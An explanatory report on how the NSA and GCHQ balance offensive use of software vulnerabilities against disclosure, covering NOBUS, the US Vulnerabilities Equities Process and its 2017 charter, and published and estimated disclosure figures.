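# Offense and defense inside signals intelligence agencies, and what the conflict implies for an AGI program run by one

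## What is the conflict between attack and defense in a signals intelligence agency?

Signals intelligence is spying by intercepting communications or by entering computers and networks. Some governments give one agency both this work and the job of protecting their own communications and computers from foreign spies. The US National Security Agency (NSA) and Britain's Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) are two examples. Their staff look for mistakes in software that can let them into foreign computers. Often the same software also runs at home. The agency can tell the company that makes the software, which can then fix it for all its customers, or it can keep quiet and go on using the mistake to spy.

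This choice drew wide criticism after 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked a large collection of the agency's documents. If an intelligence agency ran a program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, its officials would have to decide how much of that ability to use for breaking into systems and how much for protecting the public. The way agencies have handled software flaws is probably the closest precedent.

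### What the NSA and GCHQ do

The NSA's signals intelligence mission "collects, processes, and disseminates intelligence information from foreign signals", according to the agency's *Mission* page from 2013. Its protective mission, which the agency then called information assurance and now calls cybersecurity, is to keep foreign adversaries away from sensitive or classified national security information. Executive Order 12333 of 1981 sets out both roles.

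The NSA's defensive mission is narrower than an outsider might expect. *Mission Is Just The Beginning*, an NSA recruitment page, describes the goal as removing threats to "national security systems", roughly the networks that the government uses for military and classified work. It lists the customers as the Department of Defense and other parts of the US government. Hospitals and banks are not on the list, though they benefit whenever the agency gets a widely used program repaired.

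The *Intelligence Services Act 1994* gives GCHQ two functions. The first is to monitor, use or interfere with electronic emissions and the equipment that produces them, and to draw information from encrypted material. GCHQ may do this only for national security, for Britain's economic well-being in relation to people abroad, or against serious crime. The second is to advise on cryptography and on protecting information. GCHQ can advise the armed forces, the government and, where it thinks appropriate, other organisations or the general public, in Britain or elsewhere. This is a broader group than the customers the NSA describes as its own. Since 2016 a branch of GCHQ called the National Cyber Security Centre has done most of this advisory work openly. The NCSC says it helps businesses, public bodies and individuals.

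The NSA's third duty is combat support. It is a combat support agency within the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), and according to NSA's *Mission & Combat Support* it "enables computer network operations" for the United States and its allies. US Cyber Command carries out military operations of this kind, both offensive and defensive. According to MeriTalk's *Rudd Vows Review of NSA-CYBERCOM Tie* (2026), the government placed the new command beside the NSA in 2010 so that it could borrow the agency's people, infrastructure and expertise, and put one officer in charge of both. Officials meant this "dual hat" to be temporary, but it has lasted, partly because Congress barred a split until Cyber Command has the systems and tools to work alone. General Joshua Rudd now holds both posts. The Senate confirmed him in March 2026 by 71 votes to 29, according to Reuters' *US Senate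 confirms National Security Agency director, ending long vacancy*. Britain has a similar body, the National Cyber Force, which conducts offensive operations and draws on GCHQ, the Ministry of Defence, the military's science laboratory and the Secret Intelligence Service.

Military support adds to the conflict because military operators also want secret flaws. The same flaw can let a spy copy files unnoticed and a military operator shut the machine down, so both lose something if the agency reports it. The people who argue for each mission inside the NSA may also be changing. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers*, reported that the agency planned to create five new mission centers, starting in October 2026.

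### An imagined flaw, and the words for it

Suppose NSA researchers find a flaw in a popular server program that organisations use to store and share files. An attacker can run commands on the server without a password by sending it a specially malformed request. The program runs in the foreign ministry of a rival government whose correspondence the NSA wants to read, and also in American hospitals and the offices of allied governments.

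A vulnerability, or flaw, is an error in software or hardware that lets someone make it do what its owner did not intend. A well-known example is Heartbleed, which became public in April 2014. It was a flaw in OpenSSL, a software library that much of the internet relied on for encryption, and it let attackers steal information that the encryption was supposed to protect.

An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. In the example, it is the code that builds the malformed request and sends it to the ministry's server. Writing a reliable exploit for a known flaw takes further skill and time, but once it exists, a person who could never have found the flaw can run it.

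A zero-day is a flaw that the maker of a program does not yet know about, so no repair exists. Even owners who keep their systems up to date are exposed to it. Zero-days are therefore valuable, and attackers usually use them sparingly. In *Nobody But Us* (2017), a Hoover Institution essay on how American signals intelligence has changed, Buchanan counts at least five in Stuxnet, the malicious code that attacked Iran's nuclear program. He calls that number unprecedented for a single operation.

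The repair is a patch, a corrected piece of the program that the maker sends to its customers. A patch protects only the machines it is installed on, and a hospital that cannot easily switch off its servers may take months to install it.

Disclosing a flaw means reporting it to the maker for repair, as the NSA would do by writing to the server company. Retaining it means keeping it secret for the government's own use, such as entering the ministry. British officials use the same terms. When GCHQ (2018) published an outline of its procedure, it acknowledged that it does not disclose every vulnerability it finds and sometimes judges "retaining" one to be better for national security.

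Equities are the competing interests that different parts of government have in one vulnerability. Analysts who want the ministry's correspondence have an equity in keeping the vulnerability secret, and Cyber Command might too. Officials responsible for hospitals have an equity in getting it fixed. Diplomats also have an equity, since they would have to face the allied governments if the secret came out. In the United States, these departments argue their cases in an interagency review called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The word has a different meaning in British documents. *The Equities Process*, a page from IPCO, the office that oversees the use of surveillance powers in Britain, defines an "equity" as a vulnerability known to GCHQ.

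### Why the two missions came to collide

For most of the twentieth century, an agency could attack and defend with little conflict between the two. Buchanan illustrates this with two cipher machines from the Second World War, the German Enigma and the American SIGABA. Both scrambled messages with electrically driven rotors, but they were separate machines with separate owners, so attacking Enigma did not weaken SIGABA. The Allies captured an Enigma and learned to read its traffic, while American troops guarded SIGABA and had orders to destroy it rather than let the enemy take one.

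Healey's Columbia University study, *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2016), points out that the Soviet Union relied on its own communications technology during the Cold War, so breaking it put no American company at risk. The NSA's organisation reflected this separation. According to Greer (2010), for most of its first sixty years the agency gathered intelligence in a foreign arena and protected sensitive government systems in a separate domestic one.

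The internet and the spread of commercial software ended that separation. In its December 2013 report, the President's Review Group, a panel that President Obama set up after the Snowden leaks, observed that people all over the world now use the same devices, software and networks. Buchanan gives the example of a rival's military that may run Windows, as a large part of the US government does. He also notes that a criminal gang may protect its messages with the Signal encryption protocol, which the billion people on WhatsApp use too.

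Better encryption also gives agencies more reason to seek flaws in ordinary commercial products. The cryptographer Adi Shamir's rule of thumb is that attackers usually bypass cryptography rather than break it. An agency that cannot decipher a message in transit can try to enter the phone or computer at either end, where the text is readable, but it often needs such a flaw to get in.

The maker of the server program sells one product and issues one patch, so it has no practical way to repair the hospitals' copies and leave the rival ministry's copy broken. If the NSA reports the flaw, it helps both the hospitals and the ministry, and if it stays silent, it leaves both exposed to the NSA and to anyone else who finds the flaw.

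The severity of the conflict depends on who else uses the product. Healey notes that if the NSA found a flaw in a Russian-made S-400 air defense missile system, it could keep the secret without asking the Department of Homeland Security, because no American hospital relies on an S-400. He makes nearly the same point about a Chinese-made firewall, a device that filters network traffic, which few organisations in the United States use. Intercepting a foreign army's radio also harms nobody at home if the army has its own encryption. Buchanan judges that such easy cases make up a smaller share of the work than they did a few decades ago. The hard cases set the NSA against other departments and also divide it internally. David Aitel, a former NSA security scientist, wrote that "the NSA cannot agree with itself on these issues".

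### "Nobody but us"

For several decades, the American answer to this conflict has been NOBUS, short for "nobody but us," the judgment that only one's own agency could find or use a given vulnerability. If the judgment is right, the conflict disappears for that vulnerability, because the agency can leave it unfixed and no one else can exploit it.

Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, described a weakness in encryption that an attacker could use only with "four acres of Cray [super]computers in the basement". He thought the agency had no legal or ethical duty to get such a weakness patched, and could try to use it.

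Buchanan gives a possible example. Many systems set up encrypted connections with a method called Diffie-Hellman, in which both sides agree on a very large prime number, and a great many of these systems use the same few primes. One estimate is that a supercomputer costing several hundred million dollars could crack about one of these primes a year, and that cracking a single prime would open two-thirds of the world's virtual private networks (the encrypted links organisations use for remote access). Few governments could pay for and staff such an effort. It is not publicly known whether the NSA has done this, but two of the researchers who studied the weakness think it is the best explanation for what the leaked documents reveal about the agency's abilities.

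The imagined server flaw looks much less like NOBUS, because an attacker needs no special hardware, only knowledge of the mistake and an exploit. The NSA could still claim that nobody else is likely to find it, but that claim is weaker because it rests on a guess about what other people are looking for. The risk is rediscovery, in which someone else independently finds a flaw that an agency is keeping secret. The evidence on how often this happens is disputed.

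### What the agency can do with the flaw

The NSA could disclose at once. The company would write a patch, and hospitals and allies would become safer as they installed it. The loss of intelligence may be smaller than it seems, because, as Buchanan notes, an agency can keep using a disclosed flaw against targets who are slow to update, and the rival ministry may be one of them. But the hospitals may be slow too. When a patch comes out, attackers can compare the new version of the program with the old one to find the flaw, then write an exploit for unpatched machines. A hospital that delays could be less safe for a while than it was before the patch. Ian Levy, then technical director of the NCSC, is quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret* as explaining that disclosure was the default unless there was an overriding intelligence case or disclosure could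 itself make the product's users less secure. He may have been thinking partly of this risk.

The agency could instead retain the flaw for as long as it stays useful. The gains can be large and extend beyond diplomatic secrets. IPCO's examples are stopping terrorist attacks and identifying people involved in the sexual exploitation of children. Meanwhile, the hospitals and the allied governments face a risk they cannot weigh because nobody has told them about it.

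A compromise is to use the flaw for a time and then disclose it. In 2014 Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, published nine questions that officials ask about each vulnerability, including whether the government could use it briefly before reporting it. A few weeks of use might get the NSA much of what it wanted, because an operator inside the ministry's server can install other code that preserves access after the flaw is fixed. Deciding how long to wait is difficult, because each extra week brings more intelligence but also leaves the hospitals exposed for longer.

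The last possibility is to keep the flaw secret from the maker but warn some defenders. Admiral Michael Rogers told the Senate in 2014, shortly before he became director of the NSA, that when the agency withholds a vulnerability, it tries to find other ways to reduce the risk to national security systems and other US systems. In the example, it might advise government offices to block a certain kind of outside request without explaining why. This works best when few people are told, because advice sent to thousands of hospitals would soon reach people who could guess the reason for it, and then the ministry would hear of it too. Allied governments would probably get a late warning or none. The agency can also watch its own intelligence for signs that another attacker has found the flaw, and tell the maker if it sees any, but it would miss an attacker whose activity it isn't watching.

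## How does the US government decide whether to disclose a flaw?

On paper, other departments have a say in which of those options the NSA chooses. Since 2010, US policy has required any agency that finds a new flaw to submit it to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), where other departments can argue for reporting it. The public knew almost nothing about the process until 2014, and the latest public version of its rules dates from November 2017.

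### How the decision moved out of the NSA

In the early 2000s the NSA decided internally whether to disclose each flaw. Healey describes a strong procedure that compared the intelligence the agency would gain with what it would lose. No other department had a formal part in it, and the NSA's director made the final decision. Michael Hayden told Healey's team that the agency never took these decisions lightly, though in earlier years they might have "trended toward offense".

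President George W. Bush began the change in 2008, when he ordered a joint plan for using offensive cyber capabilities to help defend American systems. The plan's drafters recommended a common procedure for handling flaws, and a working group under the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, wrote one. That procedure, the U.S. Government's *Commercial and Government Information Technology and Industrial Control Product or System Vulnerabilities*, took effect on 16 February 2010 and was released in 2015.

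Much of today's process was in the 2010 policy, which required agencies to submit any flaw that was newly discovered and not publicly known. The NSA's defensive side, the Information Assurance Directorate, served as secretariat and had until the end of the next working day to pass the details to the other departments. Specialists then discussed the flaw and made a recommendation to an Equities Review Board of senior officials, which decided by majority vote if its members could not agree. A department that lost could appeal. Until the process ended, no agency could tell anyone outside the government about the flaw, including the maker, so the policy could delay disclosure as well as hinder secrecy.

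The policy exempted flaws that agencies had found before it took effect, although it expected them to volunteer any that posed especially serious risks. Healey also found no periodic review of flaws that the board had let an agency keep. (The policy did tell the secretariat to record when a vulnerability was "up for review", so its drafters may have had something of the kind in mind.)

Officials hardly used the process, which mattered more than these gaps. A former member of the National Security Council staff, which coordinates policy for the president, told Healey that the VEP "was dormant" in the years after 2010. The NSA kept running its own reviews without formally including other agencies. In December 2013 the President's Review Group recommended that the council's staff take charge, and President Obama accepted this in a secret decision in January 2014. The White House cybersecurity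 coordinator, Michael Daniel, replaced the NSA as chair of the board, and the NSA stayed on as secretariat.

### Heartbleed and the nine questions

The public learned of the new arrangement largely because of Heartbleed, a flaw the NSA says it never knew about. On 11 April 2014, days after the flaw became public, Bloomberg cited two people familiar with the matter in reporting that the NSA had known of it for at least two years and regularly used it to gather intelligence.

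Wittes (2014), in *NSA Knew About and Exploited Heartbleed---Unless it Didn't*, set that report beside the denials that followed the same day. An NSA spokeswoman said the agency learned of Heartbleed only when a private-sector report made it public. The Director of National Intelligence's office said the same of the whole federal government and added that any agency that had found the flaw earlier would have reported it to the people responsible for OpenSSL.

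The denial is more believable than the report, though no outsider can check it. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and Healey calls the claim false in his timeline. He also notes that the government had never before said publicly whether it held a particular flaw. Officials could have declined to comment, but they made a flat statement that a single leaked document might have disproved.

The same statement described the VEP as "biased toward responsibly disclosing" flaws unless there was a clear national security or law enforcement need. Healey reads this as a sign that the bias had previously been toward keeping flaws secret. But a month earlier, Admiral Rogers had told the Senate that disclosure had always been the NSA's default, so the government's own accounts are hard to reconcile.

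On 28 April Daniel (2014), in *Heartbleed*, explained what he wanted to know whenever an agency proposed to withhold a flaw for a time. Six of his nine questions are about the danger:

- How much do the internet's core, other critical infrastructure, the economy and national security systems rely on the vulnerable product?
- Does leaving the flaw unpatched impose significant risk?
- How much harm could a hostile country or a criminal group do with it?
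- How likely is it that the government would know if someone else were exploiting it?
- How likely is someone else to discover it?
- Can anyone patch it or reduce the risk in some other way?

The other three questions are how badly the government needs the intelligence, whether it could get that intelligence another way, and whether it could use the flaw briefly before reporting it.

For the imagined flaw in the file-sharing server, the first three answers favor disclosure, since hospitals run the program and an attacker needs no password. The need for the rival ministry's correspondence favors keeping the flaw secret. Daniel wrote that there were "no hard and fast rules" and did not say how much weight each question should get, so two officials could agree on all nine answers and still disagree about whether to disclose the flaw.

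He defended keeping some flaws secret, arguing that the intelligence could stop a terrorist attack, expose theft of American intellectual property, or reveal more dangerous flaws that adversaries were already using against American networks. He wrote that a huge stockpile would not be in the national interest, but neither would giving up the tool altogether.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, requested the rules under the Freedom of Information Act on 6 May 2014 and sued the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence on 1 July. The government released the 2010 policy in September 2015 with much of it blacked out, then restored some passages in January 2016, including its first official acknowledgment that agencies used flaws for "offensive" purposes. A federal court upheld the remaining redactions that March. Healey, writing eight months later, still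 could not tell how appeals had worked under the 2010 policy.

### The 2017 charter, step by step

On 15 November 2017 the White House published the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, usually called the VEP charter, which replaced the 2010 policy. Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes* attributes the release to calls for openness and to criticism after major cyberattacks that allegedly used flaws the government had withheld. The charter makes disclosure the rule "absent a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

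A flaw must go to review if the government learned of it after 16 February 2010 and it is not publicly known, meaning that its maker is unaware of it and no information about it is in the public domain. The charter covers commercial, government-built and open-source products as well as industrial control systems. It excludes badly configured devices, misuse of a product's normal features, and products designed with no security. The server flaw qualifies because the mistake is in the program and the company does not know about it. If the rival ministry had instead left its server open through careless settings, the NSA could go in without a review.

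Because NSA researchers found the flaw, the NSA submits it. The agency determines that the flaw meets the threshold and must then notify the secretariat "as soon as is practicable", with no fixed deadline. It sends a description of the flaw, a list of the affected products, and a recommendation to either "disseminate" (disclose) or "restrict" (retain). In this example, it recommends restricting. The NSA is also the secretariat, so this first step takes place entirely within one agency.

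The secretariat then has one business day to notify the contact person in each participating department and ask whether the department has an equity in the flaw. A department that claims one has five business days to say whether it agrees with the recommendation. In this case the Department of Homeland Security would probably claim an equity and object because of the hospitals. The State Department might do the same because of the allied governments. Cyber Command would likely side with the NSA.

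The NSA's specialists have seven business days to settle the matter with those who object. They can bargain because, under the charter, the choice is "not always a binary determination". The government can limit its own use of a flaw, give certain organisations protective advice without revealing the flaw, tell allied governments about it at a classified level, or alert the maker indirectly. For example, the NSA might offer to use the server flaw only against the ministry and only for three months. If the objectors refuse, the group sends options to the Equities Review Board.

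Ten departments and offices sit on the board, which meets monthly, or sooner if the need is urgent. They are the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA, and the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce. Defense's members include Cyber Command and both the offensive and defensive sides of the NSA. Justice includes the FBI. Homeland Security represents the hospitals' interests, but it also includes the Secret Service, whose investigators may want to keep a flaw secret.

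The Department of Health and Human Services has no regular seat on the board. It could join for a particular case by showing that it has an equity, but the secretariat notifies only the departments that already take part. In the example, the officials who know most about how hospitals run their computers would hear of the flaw only if a board member thought to bring them in.

If the specialists have agreed, the board ratifies their recommendation. If the board cannot reach consensus, it votes. The 2010 policy gave each department one member and required a majority, while the public part of the charter provides for a vote but doesn't specify the margin. A department that loses has five business days to contest the result, and the dispute then goes up through the National Security Council's committees. Healey reports that under the 2014 rules an appeal could go as far as the president. If the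 board has voted to disclose, the government doesn't disclose the flaw until the dispute is over. The public text has no rule that stops the NSA from using the flaw in the meantime.

After a final decision to disclose, the agency that submitted the flaw tells the maker, within seven business days when possible. The NSA would write to the server company or ask another agency to. It must also follow up. If the company ignores the report or moves too slowly for the size of the risk, the government may take other steps to protect users. The charter sets no deadline for the company's patch, and it could hardly set one for a private firm.

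After a decision to retain a flaw, the board reviews it once a year until someone discloses it, it becomes publicly known, or some other measure removes the risk. If an agency sees an attacker exploiting the flaw before the next yearly review, it must report this immediately, and discussions restart no later than the business day after the secretariat receives the report. For the hospitals, a decision to retain therefore lasts a year unless an American agency sees the attacker using the flaw.

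If the periods run one after another and each takes its full length, the specialists finish 13 business days after the NSA submits a flaw. A disputed flaw might then wait up to a month for the board's next meeting, another five business days for any objection, and indefinitely in the National Security Council. The charter also doesn't limit how long the NSA can spend analyzing a flaw before submitting it.

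### What the departments weigh

An annex to the charter sorts the considerations into four groups. The table summarises them and applies them to the server flaw.

| Group | What officials consider | The server flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive | How widely people use and rely on the product; what access an attacker needs; how likely attackers are to find the flaw and how much damage they could do; whether users can protect themselves without a patch; whether the maker will issue one and enough users will install it; whether attackers could learn the flaw from the patch; whether defenders could detect its use | Hospitals depend on the program and an attacker can enter from outside without a password, but many hospitals will patch slowly |
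| Intelligence, law enforcement and operations | How useful the flaw has been and could become; whether it works against priority targets or helps protect soldiers and civilians; whether other means would do; whether disclosure would expose sources or methods | It opens the ministry's files, and the NSA may have no other way in |
| Commercial | What would happen to the government's relations with industry if its knowledge came out | The server company would be angry, and might cooperate less afterwards |
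| International | What would happen to foreign relations if its knowledge came out | Allied governments would learn that Washington had left them exposed |

The defensive group is the longest, and it is more careful than Daniel's list because it includes what attackers can learn from a patch. The commercial and international groups cover only the damage to the government's relationships if people found out what it knew. A hospital in an allied country therefore matters mainly as a possible diplomatic embarrassment, which is easy to discount if the secret seems safe.

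Like Daniel's questions, these considerations have no assigned weights. The charter does call for repeatable methods, "to the extent possible and practical", that let officials assess benefits and risks objectively, using factors such as how common a product is and how severe the flaw is. Such methods can rank the server flaw against other flaws. They seem less able to weigh the value of a foreign ministry's correspondence against the harm of a hospital's downtime, so that comparison probably remains a matter of judgment.

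### Flaws the board does not discuss

Some flaws never reach this discussion. The charter lets agencies keep a flaw out of review when agreements with partners or "sensitive operations" restrict what the government can do with it. The partners can be foreign governments or private companies, and the restriction can be a non-disclosure agreement. The details are in a classified annex. The agency catalogues each excepted flaw internally and reports it directly to the chair of the board. The other members learn only how many flaws each department has excepted, so they cannot tell whether one of them is in a program that every hospital uses.

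A contract with a private seller can keep a flaw out of review. In 2016 the FBI paid for a way into the locked iPhone of one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. According to Healey, the bureau bought only the use of a tool, reportedly for a six-figure sum, and signed a non-disclosure agreement that barred it from learning how the tool worked. Officials decided a review would be pointless because they understood too little about the flaw to report it to Apple. Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the NSA, told Healey's team that the case should have gone to the review board.

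Healey called this a loophole and warned that any agency could use it to avoid the president's policy. The 2017 charter made an explicit exception for agreements of this kind. One argument for the exception is that a seller whose product stops working once Apple fixes the flaw will not deal with a buyer who has to tell Apple, so the government would lose the tool. But the exception also gives an agency a reason to buy a flaw on restrictive terms when it might have found the same flaw itself and had to submit it.

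The number of flaws this removes from review is not public, but Healey's figures give a rough upper limit for purchases. A leaked budget gave the NSA $25.1 million to buy software vulnerabilities in fiscal year 2013. Healey estimated that this would buy between 50 and 250 a year, and he assumed that the agency found about as many itself. If every seller had insisted on secrecy, about half of the NSA's supply would have escaped review. The true share is probably much lower, because Healey also assumed that the agency disclosed most of what it bought.

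Flaws shared by foreign partners could also bypass the board. If GCHQ, rather than the NSA, had found the server flaw and shared it on condition that the Americans tell no one, the board would not discuss it. GCHQ would decide whether to disclose it under its own procedure, in which the US Department of Homeland Security has no say. The scope of the exception for sensitive operations is the hardest to estimate, because the public text does not define "sensitive operations".

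The charter also exempts flaws from review if the government learned of them from security researchers or while responding to an attack and intends to disclose them quickly. This exemption is meant to keep the review from delaying repairs.

### Objections, and the government's answers

Critics object that the secretariat sits in the NSA, the agency with the most to lose from disclosure. The charter requires the secretariat to "remain neutral and independent", and has the National Security Council's staff coordinate the process so that no single agency leads it. The director of the process can also move the secretariat to another agency if that agency's head agrees. But the arrangement has become worse in one respect. The 2010 policy gave the role specifically to the NSA's defensive directorate, while the charter gives it to the NSA as a whole, under the authority of the Secretary of Defense.

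The NSA's role as submitter probably matters more than its role as secretariat. The secretariat keeps records, circulates papers and joins the specialists' discussions, but the charter gives it no vote. As submitter, the NSA decides when a flaw is ready for review and writes the description that the others work from. A Homeland Security official who wants to argue that criminals will soon find the server flaw must rely on the NSA's account of how hard it was to find. Moving the secretariat to another department would not remove that dependence.

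Another objection is that no statute requires any of this. The charter is executive policy, so a president can rewrite or drop it without asking Congress, and an agency that ignored it would be breaking a White House rule, not a law. A 2017 bill to write the process into law did not pass. The government's reply came from the White House coordinator, Rob Joyce, who had previously run the NSA's main hacking unit. In the statement that accompanied the charter, reproduced by Sauter (2017) in *Document*, he promised annual reports with figures and said that publication would make officials accountable. His answer is weak on this point, because the same officials decide what to publish, and under the charter the annual reports only "may" go to Congress.

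Some former intelligence officers think the process gives too much weight to disclosure. Healey cites Mike Tanji, once an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, who wrote that intelligence agencies should not put the security of the internet above their missions. David Aitel and Matt Tait, a British security researcher who once worked at GCHQ, called the VEP pointless. They saw no clear evidence that the flaws Russia and China use overlap with those the United States holds. If there is no overlap, disclosure gives up American intelligence without depriving adversaries of any flaw they use.

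Joyce accepted part of this. Because the government cannot see which flaws its adversaries have found, he thought the ones it disclosed were unlikely to be the same, and he described reporting every flaw as "tantamount to unilateral disarmament". He still rejected keeping every flaw secret, which he said many nations do. His concession is awkward for the policy he was defending, because much of the benefit of telling the server company about a flaw is that someone else may already have it or may soon find it.

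Inglis told Healey's team that the VEP exists to check the NSA's power against the country's other priorities, and was never meant to make the agency more efficient. That argument doesn't depend on how many of the flaws the NSA holds are also known to its enemies. He added that the NSA's staff "are not the smartest guys on the planet". Even if enemies have few of the NSA's flaws today, the agency is a poor judge of which ones they will get later, and it has a stake in that judgment.

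### Is the charter still in force?

The process is probably still in force, since no public document had withdrawn or replaced it as of October 2026. *After the Flood* (Daniel and Healey, 21 September 2026) argues that the process must change to handle the large number of flaws found by AI, which implies that it still exists. This evidence is indirect, but Daniel once chaired the board, and Healey is the scholar who has studied it most closely.

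Parts of the charter are out of date. It makes the White House cybersecurity coordinator, or "an equivalent successor", the director of the process, but the White House abolished the coordinator post in 2018. It also sends disputes through a system of committees that President Trump set up by memorandum in April 2017 and that later memoranda have replaced.

An executive order of June 2026 created a clearinghouse for software flaws that works alongside the VEP. The White House launched it in July under the name Gold Eagle. According to Mondaq's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* (2026), anyone can report a flaw to the clearinghouse, which then helps to check it and speed up the patch. The director of the NSA is a member. The clearinghouse handles flaws that someone has already chosen to report, so the server flaw would reach it only after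 the NSA or the board had decided to disclose it.

It is harder to establish whether departments still follow the charter closely than whether it is still in force. The 2010 policy was formally in force throughout the years when, according to the former staff member, the NSA was deciding without the other departments.

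## How many flaws does the government disclose, and who checks?

One way to test whether departments follow the charter would be to count how many flaws the government discloses and how many it keeps, but officials have published very few figures. The best known is the NSA's 2015 claim that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws it reviewed. The only public annual count covers fiscal year 2023, and it leaves out the number of flaws the government kept.

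### The 91 percent

In November 2014 Admiral Rogers, by then director of the NSA, said at Stanford University that "by orders of magnitude, the greatest numbers of vulnerabilities we find, we share." A year later, Reuters reported, the NSA said on its website that it had "historically" released more than 91% of the vulnerabilities it found in products that had been through its "internal review process" and were "made or used in" the United States. The makers had already fixed some of the rest, and the agency held back the others for national security reasons. The two statements don't quite match, since 91 to 9 is about ten to one, a single order of magnitude, but Rogers may have been speaking loosely.

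The NSA's claim is narrower than it sounds. The internal review it mentions is the agency's own procedure, not the interagency board's, and "historically" includes the years when the agency decided alone. The figure also excludes products neither made nor used in the United States. Healey suspected that the government either kept all the flaws in those products or handled them through another process. In October 2016 a senior NSA official added that the agency didn't count as retained any flaws it considered "trivial" or flaws in outdated software that the maker no longer updates. For example, the NSA might not tell Microsoft about a flaw in Windows NT, which Microsoft stopped repairing long ago.

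The figure also doesn't measure how long the NSA used a flaw before reporting it. A flaw that the agency exploited for three years and then reported would count the same as one it reported within a week. Current and former officials told Reuters that the NSA often used flaws in its own attacks first and reported them afterwards. A former White House official called it "a reasonable assumption" that much of the 91% consisted of flaws the agency had already used to gather intelligence. NSA and White House officials declined to comment on this. Denelle Dixon-Thayer, an executive at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said people could only guess at the average delay. During that delay, a target who notices the intrusion can copy the technique.

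### Healey's estimate of what the government keeps

Healey tried to estimate the number of flaws behind the percentage. For the years before 2014, he calculated what the leaked $25.1 million budget for buying flaws would buy at two sets of prices. He assumed that the NSA disclosed 91% of the flaws it bought in American and allied products. He then tripled the result to cover flaws the agency found itself and flaws other agencies bought.

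| | Uniform low price | Mixed prices |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws bought in US or allied products | 250 at $100,000 | 12 at $1 million and 32 at $250,000 |
| Flaws bought in other products | None | 2 at $1 million and 6 at $500,000 |
| Kept, if the NSA discloses 91% | About 25 | About 5 |
| Kept by all agencies from all sources | About 75 | About 15 |
| The same, if the estimate is too low by a factor of three | About 225 | About 45 |

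Healey concluded, with moderate confidence, that the government had kept dozens of flaws a year. Because the method uses the NSA's percentage, it can't be used to check that percentage. If the agency had disclosed only 80%, the same arithmetic would give about 150 kept flaws a year at the low price and about 26 at the mixed prices. Healey accepted that the true number might be in the low hundreds, though he thought this unlikely. Dickie George, a former technical director of the NSA's defensive side, had said that keeping a flaw was "very rare".

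Healey estimated with high confidence that the government kept fewer than ten flaws a year after January 2014, when the White House took over the process. His main evidence was a leak, according to which the government kept "only about two" of about 100 flaws that the White House reviewed in one year, probably 2015. A former National Security Council staff member who had worked on the process later repeated the figure in articles that the council almost certainly checked.

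Healey also pointed to the number of zero-days found in use. Researchers counted 54 or 40 worldwide in 2015, depending on the method, and he thought they would have found far more if the United States and its rivals each held hundreds. This evidence seems weaker to me than the leak, because researchers count only the zero-days they detect, and a careful spy agency tries to avoid detection.

An official told Reuters in 2015 that the proportion of serious flaws the government disclosed had "not significantly changed" under the White House. That is compatible with Healey's estimate, because a rise in disclosure from 91% to 98% looks small even though it would cut the share kept from 9% to 2%.

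Healey put the total stock in the dozens, again with moderate confidence, and found it hard to reach a figure much above 50 or 60. He assumed that an agency used up about half its retained flaws each year, and that an unused flaw had a half-life of about 12 months. He warned that a larger leak of NSA tools might push the estimate up. Such a leak came in April 2017 and included EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for Windows.

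### Thirty-nine disclosures in 2023

Congress eventually required a count of disclosed vulnerabilities. The one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, lists 39 that the government disclosed to makers or the public through the process in fiscal 2023, including 29 "initial submissions" and 10 "reconsiderations that originated in prior years". Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon published the page in early 2025.

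The page doesn't give a total for flaws reviewed or kept, so nobody outside the government can use it to calculate the percentage disclosed. If the 29 new disclosures were 91% of that year's new cases, the board kept about three flaws, and if they were half, it kept 29.

The journalist Kim Zetter, in Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, interpreted the 10 reconsidered flaws as ones that the board had earlier voted to keep. Officials did not say so, but this is the most likely reading, since the charter requires the board to review every flaw it keeps once a year. If she is right, the yearly review sometimes leads to disclosure.

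The board's reason for changing its mind is unknown. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security and a former security strategist at Microsoft, told Zetter that the board must have decided at each earlier review that the risk hadn't risen enough to stop using the flaws. In 2023 the agencies may have seen a foreign spy service using some of them, or the flaws may have stopped being useful. Use by a foreign service would be a reason to worry about the other flaws in the stockpile.

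It is also unknown how long the government had held the ten. Zetter cites a 2017 study by RAND, a research organisation, which found that flaws a private seller had made available to the government generally stayed secret for seven years or more. This affects Healey's estimate of the stock, which uses a much shorter half-life of 12 months. An agency that kept 30 flaws a year for seven years each would eventually hold about 210, before subtracting any it lost through use.

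### How 90% disclosure can leave most machines exposed

Suppose the government finds 100 flaws and discloses 90. Each of the 90 is in a program that runs on 1 million machines, while each of the 10 it keeps secret is in a program that runs on 50 million. For simplicity, assume that no machine has more than one of the flaws and that every owner installs every patch immediately.

The disclosed flaws expose 90 million machines and the retained flaws expose 500 million. Disclosure protects only the 90 million, so 85% of the exposed machines stay open to attack, even though the government can truthfully announce that it disclosed 90% of the flaws.

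If the government discloses nine flaws for each one it retains, and each retained flaw reaches *r* times as many machines as each disclosed one, the share of exposure left unprotected is *r*/(9 + *r*). That is 10% when the reach is equal, half when retained flaws reach nine times as many machines, and about 1% when they reach a tenth as many.

The assumption that every owner installs the patches favors the government. If only 70% do, another 27 million machines stay exposed and the share rises to 89%. Real machines also run many programs at once, so a hospital computer with nine patched flaws and one secret flaw is still open to anyone who knows about the secret one.

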